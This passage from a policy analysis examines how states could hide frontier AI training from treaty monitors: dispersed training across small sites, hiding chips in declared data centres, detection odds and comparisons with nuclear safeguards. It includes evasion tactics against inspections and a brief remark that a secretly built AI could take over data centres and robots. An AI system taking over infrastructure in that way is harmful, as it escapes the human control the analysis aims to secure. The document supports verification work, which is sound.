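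The main drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares this to descending two parallel valleys, where the average of the two positions may be on the hill between them.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed training run over the internet that had been reported by March 2026, which produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, and repeated the cycle, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. The model scored 67.1 per cent on a common knowledge test, against 65.6 per cent for a similarly sized version of Llama 2, which Meta trained in the usual way. But Llama 2 dates from 2023,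 and the run used only about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across its own data centres in four American regions, using bandwidth that existing connections between data centres could provide. In Google's tests, models trained this way scored 64.1 per cent on average, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training.

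Sites too small to hold a whole model can each hold a slice of it, but they must then exchange data constantly. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a test in which the developer Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model among single chips in five American data centres. The 48 chips trained at about 65 per cent of the speed they would have reached in one building. Macrocosmos stopped after two days, having used about a thousandth as much training data as Covenant-72B, so the test is weak evidence of how good the finished model would have been.

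Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many sites. Most of the chips generate answers, which they can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and only a minority need to update the model. As developers put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, more of the work will be suitable for sites that are far apart.

Nobody has reported a training run near 10²⁶ operations over the internet. The biggest AI companies have had little reason to try, because they can build large data centres, which are more efficient. Epoch AI thinks such a run is technically feasible. It doubts that volunteer networks and small companies will gather enough chips this decade, but a government could buy them.

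### The price in extra computation

Going from one site to eight has about the same effect on a model as dividing its training computation by 1.5, according to experiments that Epoch AI cites. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run on *n* sites needs

1.5^(log₈ *n*)

times as much computation as a run at one site. That is about 2.5 times as much for 100 sites and 6 times for 10,000. These are rough figures, because the experiments behind them used only a few sites.

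If 100 sites performed 10²⁶ operations between them, the model would be about as good as one trained on a single cluster with 4 × 10²⁵. A dispersed run could therefore exceed a treaty's limit long before it produced a model worth the risk.

Very small sites are a much worse option. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to register every cluster above 16 H100e. Rahman simulated a developer who kept every site below that limit, connected the sites at home internet speeds and had up to two years. After allowing for the computing lost by spreading out the work, the developer would need 34 sites and $31 million of hardware to do the equivalent of 10²⁵ operations, about three times the cost of doing it in one place. The equivalent of 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware.

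Those 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 chips, three-quarters as many as the reference cluster, which needs only a month to finish training. The resulting model would also be weak for the amount of computation used. With so few chips, each site would lack the memory for a large model, so the developer would have to train a small one on far more data than a model of that size could use efficiently. Rahman estimates that a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would produce an equally good model.

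Rahman concludes that dispersed training can cross every existing or proposed threshold. That seems right, but the simulation extrapolates to thousands of sites from results on at most 16, and its figures show costs rising steeply above 10²⁵ FLOP. Larger sites and faster links would reduce the penalty for dispersal, and a state could afford both.

### What each site would show

The table divides the reference cluster's 100,000 H100e in four ways. The 20-site version uses the 5,000-chip cluster size that Scher and Thiergart warn about, and the last column uses the draft treaty's limit. The fault rates are estimates based on how often chips failed when Meta trained Llama 3.

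| | 1 site | 20 sites | 100 sites | 6,250 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per site | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
| Power per site | 130 MW | 6.5 MW | 1.3 MW | 21 kW |
| Floor area per site | 20,000 m² | 1,000 m² | 200 m² | 3 m² |
| Time between faults at each site | 30 minutes | 10 hours | 2 days | 4 months |
| Time to match a one-site run of 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 52 days | 71 days | 159 days |

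The times come from the formula above, and Rahman's simulation suggests that the last one is far too short for sites on home internet connections.

Splitting the chips among many small sites hides them very well from satellites. A site with 1,000 H100e would fit on a tennis court and use little more electricity than 1,000 American homes. Even a site with 5,000 H100e would use less than the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's image-recognition program worked. In an image from HotSat-2's infrared camera, the roof of the 1,000 H100e site would take up about 16 pixels, enough to show that the roof was warm but not why.

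Monitors would learn little from the network traffic. Rahman estimates that each small site could take part in a run of more than 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 megabits a second, less than the average American home connection can upload. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so they would see only how much data each site sent and where. Links between large data centres are not suspicious either. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that companies are developing networks to join lawful clusters across regions because single sites are running short of power and cooling.

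Splitting the work among small sites does not reduce the number of chips the state needs, and it needs more if it is in a hurry. To match the reference cluster's 29 days with sites of 1,000 H100e each, it would need about 305 sites, because the penalty grows with the number of sites. The state would have to obtain three times as many chips without the treaty's chain of custody revealing them. It could order transformers and cooling units in smaller, more ordinary batches, but it would have to place more orders.

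A dispersed network also needs more staff. With 1,000 chips at each site, something would fail at each one about every two days, so every site would need a technician nearby. If each had ten technicians and guards, 100 sites would employ 1,000 people, and the leak model implies that every extra person raises the risk. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Rahman and Scher work, lists technicians travelling between sites among the likely sources of exposure.

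A technician who looks after 125 servers in a rented building may not know that the servers are part of a forbidden project. Dispersal both helped and hurt A. Q. Khan's network. Its factory staff in Malaysia did not know what they were making, but its many workshops and middlemen gave Western agencies more places to infiltrate.

### The chance of finding one site in a hundred

Suppose that inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of finding the single large site within a year. If the state uses *n* small sites instead, and inspectors find each with probability *q* regardless of the others, the chance of finding at least one is

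1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With 100 small sites, the chance of finding at least one is 60 per cent, the same as for the large site, when each has a chance *q* of about 0.9 per cent of being found. Dispersal lowers the chance of any discovery only if each small site is less than a sixty-fifth as likely to be found as the large one. If *q* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding at least one falls to 10 per cent, and if *q* is 5 per cent, discovery is almost certain.

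With the 305 sites needed to finish in the same time, the break-even value of *q* falls to 0.3 per cent. Satellites alone might well do worse than that against a 1.3-megawatt site. A search that also used purchase records, informers and inspections could do better, but nobody has measured *q* for any of these methods.

The formula also holds only if the sites are independent, which is unrealistic because one organisation would buy their equipment, hire their staff and choose their disguises. Suppose that inspectors are equally likely to have a good source in that organisation or to have none. Their chance of finding any given site is 1.8 per cent with the source and 0.02 per cent without it. The average is still about 0.9 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one site drops from 60 to 43 per cent. This helps the state in most years, but one well-placed informer could give away much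 of the network at once.

### What inspectors learn from one small site

Finding the reference cluster stops all the training, whereas finding one of 100 sites may stop only 1 per cent of it. If finding one site did not lead inspectors to any others, they would find about one in a year with *q* at 0.9 per cent, and the state would keep the other 99. If each find had an even chance of exposing the whole network, the chance of the network being exposed within a year would be 37 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the single large site.

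Some training methods can carry on after losing a site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, describes a central program that combines updates from whichever groups of chips respond, provided enough of them do. The team simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips in 16 independent groups, the system spent 86 per cent of its time on useful work, against 40 per cent for a single group that could drop failed chips. Google designed this to cope with broken hardware, but it would also limit the disruption to training if inspectors switched off a site. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

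Each small site has to send its updates somewhere, so its computers may hold the addresses of other sites. In the usual form of low-communication training, each site also holds a complete copy of the model. Inspectors who arrived during the training run could find the forbidden model, which is much stronger evidence than a hall of idle chips. The state would have to protect 100 copies from spies and thieves instead of one, or split the model between sites and accept much heavier data traffic between them.

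A small site might also be legal on its own if it was below the size that states had to declare. Rahman compares this to splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls for reliable ways to detect when computing power is split up for the same reason. The treaty would need to count clusters together when they work on one model, but inspectors would then have to prove that they do.

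Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e, all 100 sites would be illegal as soon as they held undeclared chips. Rahman would add a limit on the chips' total memory, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed and let a small site train a larger model. Rahman estimates that this added limit would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10²⁵ operations by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

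### Why a state has more choices than a company

A company breaking its own country's rules may have to spread its computing across many small sites, because it cannot build a 130-megawatt data centre without the police, its electricity supplier and its landlord noticing. A government controls the police and can control the grid and the land, so it can put the whole cluster inside a closed military area, as Iraq did with Tarmiya, and can choose and monitor the staff.

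Rahman's ratings of ways to stop dispersed training show how much this matters.

| Measure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on states |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
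| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

Rahman rates no measure higher than medium against a state. A government can avoid limits on internet speed by building its own network, and it can stop its citizens from reaching a foreign whistleblower programme. Rahman also considers the speed limits politically unrealistic. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the gap between the two columns is convincing.

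Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* treats dispersal as less of a problem. It argues that a few technology giants own most of the chips, that governments can easily follow their purchases, and that cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. These are good reasons to think that the American government could catch an American company, but much weaker reasons to think that inspectors could catch a foreign government, which could order its own cloud companies to falsify their records.

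### Hiding among lawful data centres

A state with a large AI industry could also put the secret chips in data centres that it has already declared. Suppose it adds 1,000 undeclared H100e to each of 100 declared sites. If each site already draws 100 megawatts, the chips raise its power use by 1.3 per cent, far too little to show up in estimates based on satellite images. The extra staff and deliveries would be equally hard to notice.

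However, inspectors have a right to visit declared sites, so the state would give them 100 chances to catch it. They would need to choose chips from the racks and look for their serial numbers in the register, because choosing from the register can reveal missing chips but not extra ones. A 100-megawatt site holds about 77,000 H100e. If inspectors could reach every rack, checking about 230 chips would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 extra chips. The state would therefore want to keep the extra chips in a room that inspectors never entered.

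More worryingly, the state could do without undeclared chips and instead use a little time on the chips in every declared data centre. Even the best power measurements that Kimpson, Baker and Graham considered leave a margin of up to 5.9 per cent, which is enough for a site the size of the reference cluster to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 196 days. Twenty such sites, which together would hold about as much AI computing power as China had at the end of 2025, could do it in 10 days. Allowing for the dispersal penalty, they could match a conventional run of that size in about 18 days.

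This is a worst case, because it assumes that the state could use the entire margin at every site and that monitors had nothing better than power meters. But low-communication training lets distant sites work together efficiently, so monitors now have to add up the small unexplained remainders across the country. Before, a small remainder at each site was fairly harmless.

Limiting the traffic between data centres would help only if the limit was very low. In Douillard's simulation of eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 gigabits a second and the new method 0.84, so the limit needed to stop the new method would be more than 200 times lower than the one needed to stop conventional training. Lawful services would have to work within the same limit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes network restrictions that would not require monitors to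 read the traffic. The company's own analysis suggests they would make it extremely inefficient to train a model larger than today's frontier models. A state content with a model of the present size might avoid most of that inefficiency.

Lawful companies may soon connect their data centres on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over many sites, which Rahman describes as 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. If such networks become normal, a monitor will learn very little from discovering that two data centres are exchanging model updates.

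### Which choice is safer for the state

If the other side relies mainly on satellites, many small sites are safer than one large one. It has a good chance of noticing a 130-megawatt site in satellite images, but little chance of recognising a 1.3-megawatt site in a rented building. Using small sites requires a longer run or more chips, and the state can manage either.

Reliable chip tracking would favour the single site, because a dispersed run that needs two or three times as many chips is more likely to leave a gap in the records. MIRI argues that if the parties located nearly all existing AI chips when the treaty began, a cheat would have few left to use. Finding that many would be hard, especially in China, where nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

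Large dispersed training runs have so far used specialised AI chips, which few factories can make. This weakens Mueller's argument, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure. The argument would be persuasive if ordinary computers could train frontier models efficiently. It still applies to any treaty that relies on finding large buildings.

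The risk of exposure by human sources could favour either one large site or many small ones. A single site has fewer people to watch and lets the state isolate them, but its staff can see how large the project is. Staff at a small site know less, although the few people who coordinate the network know where every site is. If human sources were its main worry, a state that trusts its security services would probably prefer one site, because scattered staff are harder to supervise.

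The best hiding place for the United States or China is probably the lawful data centres they already have, rather than a secret complex or 100 rented rooms. Satellites are almost useless there, so inspectors would have to count the chips, account for how their time is used and be able to enter every hall. A country with few data centres does not have that option. It would have to import nearly all its chips, and even a few rooms full of them would be hard to explain if it had declared none.

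## Whether discovery would come in time

Finding a secret AI cluster stops a forbidden training run only if the run is still going. Outsiders identified the hidden sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria before any had produced enough material for a bomb. This often took years, but it was in time because those countries needed even longer to build and run their plants. A state with a secret AI cluster could finish a training run within months.

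### How long the nuclear sites stayed hidden

The table gives each site's detection lag and the time from detection to a visit, an admission, an announcement or an attack.

| Site | Detection lag | Enough material for a bomb by then? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | 9 years (1982–1991) | No | Iraq admitted the work in under 2 months |
| Natanz | 1 to 2 years (about 2001–2002) | No | IAEA officials visited after 6 months |
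| Fordow | Under 2 years by Iran's dates, otherwise 6 or 7 | No | Western leaders announced it after 7 or 8 months |
| Al-Kibar | About 6 years (2001–2007) | No | Israel bombed it after about 5 months |

The lag for Natanz is short partly because it is counted from the start of construction. Iran had been buying centrifuge technology since 1987, so its enrichment programme was about 15 years old when the exiles named the site. Iraq's lag would fall from nine years to four if it were counted from the start of construction at Tarmiya.

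Timely discovery also depended on luck. If Iraq hadn't invaded Kuwait, nobody would have bombed Tarmiya or sent inspectors there, and the plant might have reached full output before anyone discovered its purpose. Syria's reactor was perhaps weeks from starting when Israel destroyed it, although Syria would still have had to run it and then extract the plutonium.

The last column matters as much as the lags. Governments that already knew about a site typically took several months to check their evidence, agree on a response and carry it out, while the reference cluster needs 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

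### The sites that nobody caught early

These four cases are famous because somebody exposed them, so they are a poor guide to how long secrets usually last. If 100 secret sites each had a 10 per cent chance of discovery in any year, outsiders would find about 47 of them in the first six years, after an average of 3.2 years. Anyone who studied only those 47 would conclude that discovery takes about three years, when the true average for all 100 is ten.

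A wider set of cases helps a little. The Nuclear Latency dataset, published in 2015 by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, lists enrichment and reprocessing plants around the world from 1939 to 2012, including many that never became notorious. The table adds some plants of this kind, and one reactor, all built in secret.

| Facility | Time hidden | How outsiders learned of it |
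|---|---|---|
| Soviet centrifuge plants | 34 years before an official American finding | Gradual intelligence work |
| Dimona reactor, Israel | 2 to 3 years, to 1960 | American intelligence |
| Dimona's underground plutonium plant | More than 20 years, as far as the public knew | A technician, Mordechai Vanunu, told a newspaper in 1986 |
| Kahuta enrichment plant, Pakistan | About 3 years, to 1979 | Western intelligence and the press |
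| Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant, Argentina | About 5 years, to 1983 | Argentina announced it |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 1 to 2 years, to 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

The record looks worse with these cases included. The Soviet plants and Israel's plutonium plant operated for decades before anyone described them in public, and American officials toured Dimona repeatedly in the 1960s without finding the underground plant. Argentina and North Korea chose when to disclose theirs. The Dimona reactor and Kahuta were discovered early enough to be stopped, but nobody stopped them, and both Israel and Pakistan got the bomb.

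Most of these states were outside the NPT at the time, so no treaty inspector had a right to look for undeclared plants. A good AI treaty should do better. But even a complete scholarly list can include only the plants that somebody eventually found, and records of smuggled chips have the same limit. The smuggling that Epoch AI could document is less than half of its median estimate of the total.

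### The IAEA's deadline and an AI equivalent

The standard nuclear safeguards agreement sets the goal of "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The IAEA bases what counts as timely on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. This time is short for plutonium metal and longer for natural uranium, which has to go through an enrichment plant or a reactor first.

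The first three columns below give the agency's figures. The last applies the same deadlines to AI. A cluster of *N* H100e, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaches 10²⁶ operations in time *T* if

*N* = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × *T*).

| Material | Conversion time | IAEA goal for detection | Cluster that reaches 10²⁶ operations by that deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month | 95,000 H100e |
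| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | 32,000 H100e |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | 8,000 H100e |

By this measure, the reference cluster belongs in the top row, with bomb-ready metal. If monitors could only promise to find a diversion within a year, they would have to set the significant quantity at 8,000 H100e, or a site of about 10 megawatts.

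Unlike the nuclear quantities, the clusters in the last column will shrink if better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. The number of H100e needed to train a model of the same ability in twelve months would fall from 8,000 today to about 2,700 next year and about 900 the year after.

For declared data centres, the deadline determines how often monitors must check. If inspectors come on a fixed schedule, a cheat can start the day after they leave. Unannounced visits are better, but if they average one every 90 days, the chance of one falling within a 29-day run is

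1 − exp(−29 ÷ 90) = 28 per cent.

Inspectors would have to visit every site once every 13 days on average to raise the probability of detection to 90 per cent, which the IAEA treats as high. Sensors that report continuously would be far cheaper, if states accepted them.

Neither helps with an undeclared site, because nobody visits it. There, monitors have to find the cluster while the state is still assembling it.

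### How quickly a state could build and train

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 Nvidia chips, almost exactly as many as in the reference cluster, into a disused appliance factory in Memphis. xAI says construction took 122 days. A state that built at this pace and then trained for 29 days could go from an empty building to a finished model in about five months. Israel took roughly that long to bomb the al-Kibar reactor after obtaining photographs of it.

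A secret project would probably be slower than xAI's, since xAI could hire freely and order openly from its suppliers. It might take two years to build, like many commercial data centres. Or the state might already have the cluster running lawful work before the treaty begins and then leave it out of its declaration, so that only the training would remain.

These starting points make an enormous difference to a search of any given quality. Take monitors who have a 60 per cent chance of finding the site in a year, with the chance spread evenly over time. The probability that they find it before the model is finished is

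1 − 0.4ᵗ,

where *t* is the length of the project in years.

| What the state still has to do | Time needed | Chance of discovery before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Build for two years, then train | 25 months | 85% |
| Build as fast as xAI, then train | 5 months | 32% |
| Train on a cluster it already has | 29 days | 7% |

In practice the chance of discovery isn't constant over time. Construction and chip purchases leave more traces than a month of training does, so the first two figures may be too low. But all three count discovery on the last day as a success. If governments needed just two weeks to respond, the third figure would fall to 4 per cent, and if the response were as slow as at al-Kibar, the second would fall to almost zero.

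There is little evidence yet about how long detection takes in practice for AI, but the data centres planned in Yiwu County offer a hint. At least six months after local governments approved them, Bloomberg's sources on American smuggling investigations had not heard of them, even though the companies had named the chips in public documents.

According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*, Nvidia replied that posting a web page about restricted chips is not the same as building and operating a data centre. That is fair, since the investigators may have missed the project because it never got its chips. But a monitor who waits for proof that the chips have arrived loses most of the available warning time.

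### What late discovery can still achieve

If inspectors arrive a month after the training run ends, the state can hand over all 100,000 chips and keep copies of the finished model. Uranium can't be copied, and each bomb uses some up, so a state that loses its enrichment plant is left with only the uranium it still has.

Late discovery would still do some good. Large-scale use of a model and development of its successor both take many chips, so confiscating them would slow both. Other governments could also impose penalties, prepare defences or drop their own restraint.

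How useful the secret model is by the time it is discovered depends on whether others have kept developing AI. A year-old model is well behind if there is no treaty, but if a treaty has halted development elsewhere, the model stays ahead for as long as the others comply. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites data suggesting that the length of software task an AI model can complete doubles about every seven months. A hidden project that kept up that pace for six years, the lag at al-Kibar, would go through ten doublings. With a small cluster, it would almost certainly fall short of that, and the most detailed public attempt to model a secret AI project examines how far short.

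### The AI Futures Project's estimates

That attempt is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. *AI 2040* uses a fictional history to present Plan A, the proposal in which developers publish their algorithms. In this history, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. World computing power keeps growing under supervision, while regulators hold back new algorithms.

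A supplement called *Covert AI Projects* estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power out of the deal. The median is about 0.5 per cent, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by another team member, who thinks an American project could probably hide a similar share.

The range assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. It covers what China could divert without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence of a violation, so American analysts might still have plenty of grounds for suspicion.

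Half a per cent would have been about 110,000 H100e at the end of 2025, slightly more than the reference cluster. In the scenario, there are about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the full range would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million, or 2 to 28 reference clusters.

Smuggling under export controls suggests that the AI Futures range may be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3 per cent of the world total, double the top of that range. A state could probably hide fewer chips under a treaty, but the AI Futures range still depends heavily on the assumption of competent American enforcement.

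### Why so small a share might not matter

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100e. The secret project needs until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, while an unrestricted race would get there in 2031. The AI Futures Project explains the difference by the secret project's very limited computing power, which is a key driver of progress. In that race, roughly half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has.

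In Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes the final acceleration towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same rule held for a 200-fold cut, the slowdown would be

6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62 times,

and the range would be 18 to 120 times. That is a long way to stretch a rule about tenfold cuts, and it leaves out what the project could learn from everybody else.

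It could learn a lot, because Plan A makes research public. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts a number on this. It attributes half of progress to algorithms and data and the other half to training computation, whose results are stored in the models themselves. If 67 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second reach the secret project, then

0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38 per cent

of all progress leaks. (The post labels the 67 per cent as the share *defended*, but its total works only if that is the share that leaks.) Strict secrecy would cut the leak to 7 per cent, at the cost of hiding from the public almost everything it would need to judge whether AI development was safe. The authors prefer openness, and want most progress to come from building more chips, since chips are harder to steal than ideas.

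The AI Futures Project considers it very likely that outsiders would eventually detect a secret project with 500,000 H100e, though it is less sure of this than of its other claims. It expects that by 2040, better lie detectors and monitoring technology will make governments very confident that no such project exists. The plan accepts that detection could take a long time because it expects the secret project to take even longer. Nuclear inspectors discovered secret projects in time because centrifuges were slow, and the plan relies on a chip shortage to slow a secret AI project in the same way.

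*Five counterintuitive insights* estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act. It considers a collapse of the deal the bigger danger, and cites a colleague's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously decays in its first ten years. Larsen adds that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

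### Objections to the estimates

The argument depends on the claim that computing power drives progress, which Kaplan's disclosure in December, five months after the scenario came out, weakens. If algorithms matter more than assumed, a secret project that can copy published ones catches up sooner, and the acceptable lag gets shorter.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, argues that a country or company could have superintelligence "within a week" if it secretly used the "dry tinder", the stock of chips and forbidden algorithms that builds up while the deal holds. No inspection system with a human in it reliably works that fast. The estimate is speculative, and it concerns a cheat with a large lawful stock of chips rather than one hiding half a per cent, so it is mostly an objection to letting the stock grow. Plan A's answer is to build new American data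 centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily attack them and the owner would destroy them first.

Others thought the AI Futures Project worried too much. One commenter in the thread announcing its scenario would rather dismantle most of the world's chip industry. In a world that serious about stopping AI, the commenter thought spies would have an over 70 per cent chance of uncovering a secret project, and expected other countries to bomb it. Chips also tend to fail after about five years, and the project would have nowhere to buy new ones. According to another reply, a hidden stock of chips should also shrink as new leaders change course, staff talk and officials are tempted to sell.

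Kokotajlo replied that in Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips confer little strategic advantage because everybody else has vastly more. If the others had given up their chips, the same cluster might be the most powerful in the world, and its owner could spend a decade improving its algorithms. That seems right, and it means that a stricter treaty needs better detection than a looser one. But the commenter reasonably answered that a clever AI built in secret could do more harm in a world full of data centres and robots that it might take over.

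The same commenter doubted that either government would cheat if both truly feared AI. A critic replied that fear would only lead them to agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it. Governments sometimes keep promises they would benefit from breaking, but monitors can't rely on this.

According to a further reply, cheating would more likely consist of quiet, deniable violations, each too small to provoke retaliation, than of a secret data centre. The reply added that nuclear arms control took about twenty years to develop real verification, for a technology that barely changed in that time, whereas AI changes within months.

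*What Plan A Cannot Verify* acknowledges that the plan was tested against a secret Chinese programme, hidden under a hydroelectric dam, that probably fails. But it objects that verification only produces evidence, which officials who would rather not act can explain away. This is especially easy when the evidence is ambiguous, and the AI Futures range is by definition an estimate of how much China could take while the evidence stayed ambiguous.

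### Adding up weak clues

Several ambiguous clues can together make a strong case. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if there is a secret cluster, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. Analysts start with the odds they would have given beforehand and multiply:

new odds = old odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃.

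This example uses invented probabilities. Analysts think a large warehouse has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a cluster, or odds of 1 to 9. They then get three clues.

| Clue | Probability if there is a cluster | Probability if there isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roof is warm in infrared images | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Chips are missing from a nearby firm's records | 50% | 10% | 5 |
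| An informant reports a secret AI project there | 30% | 5% | 6 |

The warm roof raises the probability to 31 per cent (odds of 4 to 9). Adding the missing chips brings it to 69 per cent, and adding the informant brings it to 93 per cent. Any one of these clues alone would have left the analysts' estimate below 50 per cent.

The absence of a clue is also evidence. If the roof had been cool, the ratio would have been 20 ÷ 80, and the probability would have fallen from 10 per cent to under 3 per cent.

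The multiplication works only if the clues are independent, meaning that once you know whether there is a cluster, knowing one clue doesn't help you predict the others. Suppose the informant had heard about the missing chips and guessed the rest. Such a person might come forward 30 per cent of the time if there was a cluster and 25 per cent if there wasn't. The ratio would drop from 6 to 1.2, and the final probability from 93 per cent to 73. Analysts who didn't know where the informant got the story would be far too confident, much as American agencies were about Iraq in 2002.

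A rival government might also have invented the informant to discredit the accused state, or an exile group might have done so to provoke a crisis. If there is a 15 per cent chance of a planted report whether or not the cluster exists, the probability of hearing a report rises to about 40 per cent with a cluster and 19 per cent without. The ratio falls to 2.1, and the three clues together put the probability of a cluster at 82 per cent. If the analysts then prove that this informant was a fake, they should return to 69 per cent rather than drop to zero, because the warm roof and the missing chips are still evidence. A cheating state could exploit this mistake by planting an absurd report about its own site and then exposing it.

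| How analysts should treat the informant | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Independent witness | 93% |
| Possible plant | 82% |
| Repeating the story of the missing chips | 73% |
| Proven fake | 69% |

The starting probability matters more than any of this. Ten per cent is reasonable for a building that intelligence analysts have already singled out. If a computer program had picked the building from satellite images, along with a thousand innocent ones, the starting probability would be about 0.1 per cent, and the same three independent clues would raise it only to 11 per cent. Analysts can argue for months about the right starting probability, because there is no record of past AI treaties on which to base it.

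Clues also take time to arrive. If one came every two months, a government that insisted on being 93 per cent sure would be ready to act after six months, a month after a project at xAI's pace had finished its model. A government that asked to look inside the warehouse as soon as the roof was found to be warm would have three months left. It would be wrong about two times in three, so it could reasonably ask only if the treaty had made such visits routine.
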